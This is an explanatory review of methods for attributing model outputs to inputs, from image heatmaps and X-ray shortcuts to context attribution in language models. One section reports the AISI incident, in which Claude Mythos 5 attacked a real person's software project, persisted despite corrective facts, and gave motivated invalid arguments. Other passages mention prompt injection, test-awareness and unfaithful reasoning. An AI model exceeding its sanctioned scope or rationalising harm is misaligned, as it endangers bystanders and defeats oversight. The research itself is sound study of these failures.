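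*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further faults in the randomization test. Maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because one noise pattern never resembles another. Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and a faithful map should still show that. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the influential areas better than plain or integrated gradients did, although guided backpropagation had done worse on the randomization test.

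None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the model. But failing the test is a poor reason on its own to reject a method, and passing it is weak evidence that the method's maps are useful. Grad-CAM passed for both networks that Chapagai and colleagues studied, yet its maps barely helped identify wrong diagnoses.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Much of the practical evidence on saliency maps comes from medical imaging, though most of it comes from testing models on hospital records rather than studying them in clinical use. The main concern is shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

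In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

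To see how a network could recognize the hospital, the researchers trained another one to do so, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. Its activation maps highlighted image corners, particularly the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from.

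Zech and colleagues then tested whether differences in pneumonia rates led networks to use this information. They assembled new datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
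| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks seemed to perform better but did worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

A team led by Su-In Lee found shortcuts in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The models' accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals, Imaging Technology News reported. The team edited X-rays and confirmed what its saliency maps had suggested, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the left-right markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of disease,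 and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

It is unclear whether such models affected patients. Clinical Lab Products reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave, one of the researchers, thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

Newer models still show possible shortcuts. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for correct predictions and saw attention to visible artifacts in nine. Heatmaps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) highlighted the lower lungs, where the disease often shows, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

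Shortcuts are harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artificial signals. The explanations they tested were ineffective at detecting signals the user did not already know about, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also pointed to a signal that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some methods, but it compares models with and without a shortcut, and an assessor usually has only the model under review.

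### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Researchers often check a map by asking whether its brightest point falls inside the area that radiologists outlined. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that two radiologists drew the reference outlines for one set of X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the same images independently to show how often experts agree. Using 520 findings from that set, Chapagai and colleagues found that the radiologists' points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside it 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

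The average hit rate conceals wide variation between diagnoses. For the convolutional network, the rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at NIH, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. A low rate could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network used something outside the outline. If a network relied on a metal token, for example, a faithful map would always highlight the token instead of the lungs.

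*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports much better results. Across 912 images, the equivalent rate was 91%, and radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the heatmaps. But each radiologist read the scans first without heatmaps and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scans again.

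Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap can warn a doctor that a particular diagnosis is wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills 60% of an image and gets 90% of the attribution, the concentration is 1.5. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold, helped identify them. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

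Adding map concentration to an error detector based on confidence improved its AUROC by at most 0.011 at any hospital, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUROC of the convolutional network's detector by 0.023. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at NIH, where the researchers had calibrated the detector, but more likely to accompany correct findings in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which diagnoses the network flagged.

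The results were probably poor because the map highlights the chest whether the network classifies something in the lungs correctly or incorrectly, so a heatmap in the right place is not a reason to trust a diagnosis. The study didn't test whether radiologists could learn more from the maps than this single measure captures.

### From a highlighted region to a critical input

A pixel's row and column aren't useful on a list of critical inputs, so the first step is to group pixels into regions. Software can divide an image into patches of similar brightness or outline the organs, and a person can label objects such as markers and tubes. With integrated gradients, a region's attribution is the sum of its pixels' attributions. Large regions get more attribution because of their size, so it helps to adjust for area, as Chapagai and colleagues did.

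Some patterns, such as blur or an unusual contrast setting, have no particular location. For these, an assessor can collect images with and without the pattern, find an internal feature that separates the two sets, and measure how the output changes as that feature gets stronger. Either approach should end with a specific hypothesis, for example that the network uses the left-right marker.

The assessor then edits the suspected input and runs the network again. Suppose the predicted pneumonia risk for an X-ray falls from 0.70 to 0.40 when the assessor replaces its marker with one from another hospital. If swapping other patches of the same size changes the risk by only 0.02 on average, the marker itself probably caused most of the drop. The assessor should repeat this on many images and also try the reverse swap. Patches from real X-rays are better than black rectangles, which could affect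 the output just because the network wasn't trained on them.

If the prediction doesn't change, the marker may still matter, because other parts of the image may carry the same information. In the pneumonia study, most parts of the image revealed the hospital, so an assessor could have edited one region after another without changing the prediction. Changing the pneumonia rates in the training data exposed the critical input, which was the hospital where the X-ray was taken.

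## Finding which parts of a prompt change a language model's behaviour

The inputs to a language model differ from one prompt to the next, unlike the fixed columns of a loan file, so an assessor has to decide where one input ends and another begins. A prompt can include a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), the user's text, documents that software has retrieved, results from tools such as a search engine, and earlier turns of the conversation. In long tasks, many systems replace the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. An assessor can treat each of these as one input or divide them into paragraphs, sentences, words or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Using smaller pieces locates an influence more precisely but requires more tests, and removing a single word often leaves nonsense.

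The assessor also has to define the output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the simplest output is the probability of one token, such as "yes". The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The probability of a single answer can't measure whether a model deceives its users, because a model can deceive people in countless different words. The assessor instead runs the same prompt many times, classifies each run as deceptive or not, and uses the rate of deception as the output.

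A passage that led a model to make a statement may not support that statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding the passages that caused a statement "contributive attribution" and finding passages that support it "corroborative attribution". If a model misreads a sentence about a drug dose, that sentence caused the model's answer but doesn't support it. Researchers normally judge a chatbot's citations by whether they support the text, so even accurate citations don't show what the model used.

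### Removing passages at random

The most direct test is to remove one passage and see how much the probability of the original answer falls. This takes one run per passage. It can miss the influence of a fact that appears in two passages, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

ContextCite removes random sets of passages instead:

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Keep or remove each sentence at random, then calculate the probability p of the original answer given what is left.
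3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times, and convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of unhelpful sentences to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

Suppose a lender describes the applicant from the credit example in three sentences, about low income, high debt and a recent move, and asks a language model whether to refuse the loan. Suppose also that the probability of the answer "refuse" follows the formula f, with a removed sentence counting as zero. The log-odds of "refuse" are then 0 with both the income and debt sentences, −1.39 with debt alone, −1.73 with income alone and −2.94 with neither. A linear model fitted to these log-odds for every combination of sentences, without LASSO's penalty, gives income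 a weight of 1.30, debt 1.65 and the move 0.

This linear model predicts a probability of 0.49 when all three sentences are present, close to the true 0.50. The interaction between income and debt accounts for 0.20 of the 0.45 gap in probability but almost disappears in log-odds. Whether two inputs interact can therefore depend on the scale the assessor uses for the output.

ContextCite needs few runs because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering or news-summarization datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat rankings based on gradients, similarity of meaning, removing one sentence at a time, and attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each earlier token. Attention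 did nearly as well as ContextCite for one model but poorly for the other, so it is not a reliable guide to which passages matter.

The researchers also tested prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the context to take over the answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is useful for finding out why an answer went wrong, but an instruction that controls the whole answer is probably one of the easiest influences to detect.

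One weakness of ContextCite is that it measures the probability of only one wording. Removing a passage could lower that probability just by making the model write "€500 is the limit" instead of "the limit is €500", which means the same thing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that the usual tests of such methods have the same problem, since they also rely on probabilities and don't check whether the answer is correct.

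Other researchers have made it cheaper to remove inputs one at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes testing large blocks of text before individual sentences, and using a smaller model as a stand-in, which gives up some accuracy for speed. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method gradually reduces the model's attention to tokens and uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each one. To keep the error near ε, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to

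√log(1/ε) / ε

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the work. The proof assumes that the joint effects of many tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens rises. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run.

### Searching for combinations

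A method that scores each word separately misses effects that depend on words in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" are favourable only as a pair. Testing every combination is impractical, since 100 inputs form about 75 million groups of five.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term, F(T), for each group of inputs T:

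output = sum over all groups T of (−1)^(number of inputs in T that are removed) × F(T)

For the lender's prompt, the terms are 0.225 for the empty group, 0.10 for income, 0.125 for debt and 0.05 for income and debt together, which sum to 0.50. Removing the income sentence reverses the sign of both terms that contain income, so the output becomes 0.225 − 0.10 + 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.20. Every term that contains the move is zero.

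A prompt with 100 sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, one for each subset of sentences, but nearly all are usually close to zero. SPEX chooses which sentences to remove so that the terms fall into separate sums, most of which contain at most one large term. It then changes which sentences it removes and records whether each sum changes sign. From the pattern of sign changes, it uses an error-correcting code to identify the sentences that belong to the large term.

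*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed by using another regularity. When a group of inputs matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving one input out of an important group were also important. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random selections of the inputs and trains a collection of decision trees to predict the results. Trees are good at learning such nested patterns. It then extracts the terms from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the tasks tested.

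| Method | Model runs for 100 inputs | Finds combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 101 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in published tests | No |
| ProxySPEX | about 2,000 | Yes |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | Yes |

Both teams measured accuracy by removing new random sets of inputs and checking how well each method predicted the output. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a LASSO model of individual inputs, the kind ContextCite uses. Shapley values did worse than always guessing the average output, but they are not designed for this task.

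Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on a question whose answer depended on three of 128 sentences, and it ranked those three as the most important group of three. In another test, they changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, answered a question about this version incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was responding to the original puzzle.

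Like shuffling columns in a table, these methods create unrealistic inputs, because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything people write. Removing whole sentences is safer. SPEX can also fail if an answer depends on many combinations, and even 2,000 runs of a large model on a long prompt can be expensive.

### Following influence through the network

Removing a passage from a prompt shows that it matters, but not how the model uses it. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace the steps between the prompt and the output. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a replacement model to reproduce the signals inside the original using a small number of internal features at a time. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. For a given prompt, software then calculates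 how much each token contributes to each active feature, and how much those features contribute to later features and to the output.

The software calculates a token's influence on an output by multiplying the contributions along each path between them and adding the products. Suppose "France" contributes 0.6 to an internal feature for countries, which passes 0.5 of its strength to the output "Paris". "France" also contributes 0.2 to a feature for European cities, which passes 0.4 of its strength to "Paris". The total influence of "France" on "Paris" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38.

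In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built such graphs for OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. Disabling the internal features and paths that the graphs identified changed the probability of the output much more than disabling random ones. The graphs therefore identified parts of the network that matter, though they may have missed others.

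The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original model's signals perfectly, and the graph can only show the difference as unexplained error. The replacement model also takes the attention pattern as given, so a graph can show that information from a retrieved document reached the answer, but not why the model attended to that document instead of another, which may be what the assessor wants to know. The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

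A graph with a node for every token also becomes unwieldy for long prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs that cover whole turns of a conversation. In one test, the system prompt had 12 paragraphs with different instructions, and each of eight queries called for one of them. The relevant paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral query. The test needs this baseline because some paragraphs might get a large share whatever the user asks. However, the relevant paragraph's share can exceed its baseline without being the largest.

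### Changing one fact and comparing rates

In safety investigations, the output is often something a model does during a long task, and deleting text can make the task incoherent. Assessors therefore edit it. They write two versions of a scenario that differ in one fact, run each version many times, classify what the model did and compare the rates. The number of runs they need depends on how small a difference they want to detect:

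runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a rate of 20% from one of 30%, the assessor needs

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

runs of each version, or 580 in total. With only 25 runs of each, the assessor would detect the difference about one time in eight. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 runs of each version.

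Testing 12 edits separately against the same original scenario would take 3,770 runs, with 290 for each edit and 290 for the original. The assessor can avoid most of these runs by including each edit in a random half of the runs, so that every run counts towards all 12 comparisons. About 580 runs could then be enough if the edits don't interact strongly.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how 12 aspects of a scenario affected unsanctioned behaviour in several simulated environments. Conflicts and threats made it more common. The researchers also guarded against regression to the mean, which can make a useless edit appear to work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs of every scenario, and an assessor picks one scenario because the model misbehaved in 10 of 25 runs. If the assessor edits that scenario and runs it another 25 times, the model will misbehave in about five of them even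 if the edit has no effect. The assessor should therefore rerun the original scenario too, instead of relying on the runs that led to its selection.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI models when some of them took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person, whom it described as simulated. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

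The full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers started from the model's summary of its own earlier work, at a point where it was about to act. The summary contained misleading words suggesting that the person was simulated, and the researchers replaced these with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and unconnected to the test, and that the model was using the real internet. The model continued the task from there, but with simulated tools that could not affect anyone. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces.

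The additions did not lower the rate of attack. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, a result that would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate had been below about 89%. But when the researchers asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task.

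The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and the number of runs in which it attacked fell from 25 of 25 to three of 25. The prohibition therefore had a large influence, unlike the facts alone, but 25 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 31%. Because the task always resumed just before the attack, the experiment doesn't show whether the same facts would have discouraged the model from planning it.

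Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models' answers clearly conflicted with their actions.

In a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Signs in the input that a scenario is a test may therefore influence behaviour. To measure that influence, assessors would have to change those signs and keep everything else the same, which is difficult when they don't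 know which signs the model detects.

### What models report about their own inputs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't reliably name the inputs that affected the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones also leave out important considerations. In the AISI experiment with the edited summaries, the models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

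A model can also cite an input that doesn't justify its conclusion. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the person was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, such as that the person must be simulated because they used AI coding tools. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than any other model in the comparison. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue, which the researchers interpret as a form of motivated reasoning. If that is right, the AI tools cited in the model's explanation might have had little effect on its decision. An assessor could check by removing mentions of the tools from the scenario and running it again.

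Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict the effects of changes to their prompts. They sampled a model's answers to an original prompt and an edited one, then asked the model whether the edit would change its answer. In another task, the model chose which part of a prompt would most affect its output if removed.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a simple maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would make no difference. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a problem would use at least one function from a list of common ones, but only one of its five solutions did.

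Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model will be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model's predictions were than those of a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. The models showed some skill but were far from perfect, and some smaller models predicted the effects of edits better than several of the strongest ones.

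Training on examples of this kind improved the overall scores of open models from three families, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks not used in training. The researchers tested whether the gains transferred between models and concluded that the gains did not consistently come from introspection. A trained model may instead have learned how language models usually react to such edits. In that case, its predictions could still be useful, but an assessor could get similar ones from a different model.

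## Testing whether an attribution or ranking can be relied on

The methods described so far can give different results for the same model, so assessors need ways to check a result before they act on it. They mainly want to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes and isn't merely plausible. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many common measures unreliable. Most tests of faithfulness either remove inputs and measure how the output changes, or use artificial data for which the correct explanation is known.

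### Removing the top-ranked inputs

If a prediction depends mostly on a few inputs, removing them should change it a lot, and keeping only them should preserve most of it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a score for each idea, where k is the number of top-ranked inputs:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only its top k inputs)

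A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the credit applicant with low income and high debt, suppose the assessor removes inputs by setting them to zero and tests only the top-ranked one. A ranking with debt first scores 0.35 for comprehensiveness and 0.30 for sufficiency, and one with income first scores 0.30 and 0.35. A ranking with the recent move first scores 0 and 0.45, which shows that it is wrong. The test would also have shown that the Shapley values in the savings example were misleading, because changing the top-ranked input alone makes no difference there.

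The test assumes that the replacement value represents only the absence of the input, so impossible cases are a problem for it, as they are for permutation. The result also depends on the removal rule, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. With matching, removing income leaves the prediction at 0.50, because L can still be inferred from M. A method therefore has an advantage when it removes inputs the same way the test does.

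An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence than a changed one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of a network's internal features with the measured effects of deleting them. Most associations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But deleting a feature seemed to change many other internal features by amounts too small to detect individually, so the paper warns against concluding from a null result that no feature carries the effect.

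### Retraining without them

An assessor can avoid unfamiliar cases by training a new model after removing the inputs. In a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the assessor ranks the inputs by their average attributions and replaces the top 5% with their average values in both the training and test data. The assessor then trains a new model, measures its accuracy and repeats the process with larger shares of the inputs. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

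Like dropping an input and retraining, ROAR measures how much information the remaining inputs contain, not what the original model used. The correct order for the lender's formula is debt, income, recent move. Swapping the last two would be a serious error, but it wouldn't change the ROAR score, because once the assessor removes the top two inputs, a model retrained on the recent move alone predicts as well as one retrained on income alone. ROAR also requires the training data and the means to retrain. Krishna, Han and colleagues note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people often use attributions when they have no access to the underlying model.

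### Models whose true influences are known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating data themselves. They still have to decide whether the true influences are those in the data or those in the trained model, because the model may have learned the wrong relationship.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tries to use images in which the region marked as correct is also the region the model relies on. The images show circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and the correct attribution map covers only the shape. Because the models identified about 99% of the shapes correctly, the paper assumes they relied on the shapes and not the backgrounds. That is reasonable, but a model might need only a corner to recognize a square, and a faithful map would then highlight less than the "correct" one.

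Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure true influence on the trained model. They build images, tables and time series from parts they can remove cleanly, and define a part's true influence as the fall in the model's output when that part is removed. They report significant limitations in nine widely used methods. However, their definition still involves a choice. In the credit example, with zeros as the baseline, it would give income 0.30 and debt 0.35. The Shapley values of 0.20 and 0.25 would then count as wrong, even though they are correct under a different definition of influence.

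Controlled data can also reveal biases in attribution methods. *Feature salience* (2026) describes experiments with watermarked images and images of varying lightness. A pattern's attribution depended more on how much the pattern stood out than on how useful it was for the task. For most methods, inverting the colours reversed the effect of adding a watermark. This is another reason to confirm a heatmap by editing the image.

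### A benchmark with no overall winner

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on artificial and real data, including one it introduces, also called AGOP-IxG. This method works like gradient × input, but first filters the gradient to emphasize directions in which the model's output varies consistently across the training data.

The three artificial tasks each had 5,000 cases, three classes and 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. In the first task these inputs had a linear effect, in the second they acted partly through squares and waves, and in the third mainly through products of two inputs. Katakam trained neural networks on these data and calculated how closely each method's ranking matched the true ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match. He then applied ROAR to two real datasets, removing up to half the inputs. The table shows his ROAR scores converted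 into average accuracy over the range of removals.

| Method | Linear task, match with truth | Nonlinear task, match with truth | Interaction task, match with truth | Income data, accuracy after removal | Card default data, accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 79.5% | 75.1% |
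| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Higher scores are better for the match with the truth, and lower scores are better for accuracy after removal. AGOP-IxG had the best match on all three artificial tasks. On a separate measure, the share of truly important inputs that a method ranked at the top, LIME did best on the linear task (0.915 against 0.895) and SHAP led by 0.001 on the nonlinear one. On the real data, AGOP-IxG came last for income and third for card default, but the methods differed by less than two percentage points, and Katakam concludes that none had a meaningful advantage.

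All the methods did poorly when inputs interacted. In the third task, 14 of the 20 inputs had no effect on the outcome, so dividing credit equally among all the inputs would give these 14 70% of the total. LIME gave them 63%, SHAP 50% and AGOP-IxG 40%.

AGOP-IxG may not be as far ahead as the artificial tasks suggest, for two reasons. First, Katakam defined the correct attributions by multiplying gradients by inputs, which resembles his own method more than it resembles SHAP. Second, he calculated them from the function that generated the data, not from the trained network. The networks had learned the random errors in the training labels, so they may have used some of the irrelevant inputs, and a faithful method would then give those inputs some credit. Katakam scored only cases that the network classified correctly, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a network can get the right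 answer partly for the wrong reasons.

The income data also show the weakness of ROAR. When Katakam removed the top 5% to 10% of inputs, accuracy rose slightly for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. He attributes this to correlated inputs that could replace the removed ones, which can explain why accuracy did not fall but not why it rose.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably show how a model's output would change if an input changed, which is something people often use them for. This failure can occur even when the method is well tuned and the test is sound.

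The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The input must also be able to take a range of values around its current one, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that range. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, however a model behaves near the case, it could behave in many different ways farther away. ReLU networks generally meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

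Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the input increases, and has a rule for deciding this from the attribution. Let sensitivity be the rule's guaranteed chance of recognizing a falling output, and specificity its guaranteed chance of recognizing a rising one. Whatever the rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and always answering "falling" achieves 1 for the first and 0 for the second. No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

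A model with one input shows why:

f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0

The output is 0 at the baseline and 0.64 at x = 0.8. Completeness requires the attribution to equal this difference, so it is +0.64. Raising x to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.36, although a user might conclude from the positive attribution that increasing x would increase the output. At x = 0.2 the attribution is also +0.64, but raising x to 0.3 increases the output to 0.84.

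The proof generalizes this. We can keep the curve unchanged above 0.7 and replace the rest with a straight line that ends at a different height at x = 0. If that height is 0.64, the attribution at x = 0.8 becomes 0, and if it is 1, the attribution becomes −0.36. Other heights can produce any other attribution without changing the model's behaviour near 0.8. The same construction works for a curve that rises near 0.8. Two models can therefore have the same attribution but opposite behaviour, so no rule that uses only the attribution can be right about both. For models with several inputs, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-input case.

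This result covers the worst case, so attributions might still work well for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do. The first comes from a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of change for between a quarter and half of the curves.

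They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to move an input to raise the output, and whether they could show if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

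The theorem undermines the common inference that an input with a Shapley value close to zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that made this inference about the rules' effect on the measured survival benefit. The attributions can still be correct as a division of the gap between a prediction and a baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to the credit model, whose inputs have only two possible values, or to models known to be linear.

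### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant cases. For the curve above, running the model at 0.8 and 0.9 shows that the output falls. An assessor who wants to know whether a particular applicant would get the loan with €5,000 more income also needs only two runs. Unlike an attribution, the result doesn't depend on a baseline, but it doesn't show whether the applicant could realistically earn more.

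The cost rises when the assessor doesn't know which change to try. Suppose the question is whether any change of up to δ in one input moves the output by at least ε, and the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If the assessor tries n random values, the chance of missing such an effect is at most

(1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs reduce that chance to 8%. But if ten inputs can change together, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect with a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

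That is practical for a small model but not for a large language model with a long prompt. The calculation also requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, which assessors rarely know for a real network. If the output has a narrow spike, random queries can easily miss it. Attributions are still useful for deciding which changes to try first.

### How often methods disagree

Many practitioners run several attribution methods on the same prediction and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, usually the top five or ten, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought it made no sense to compare the attribution scores directly.

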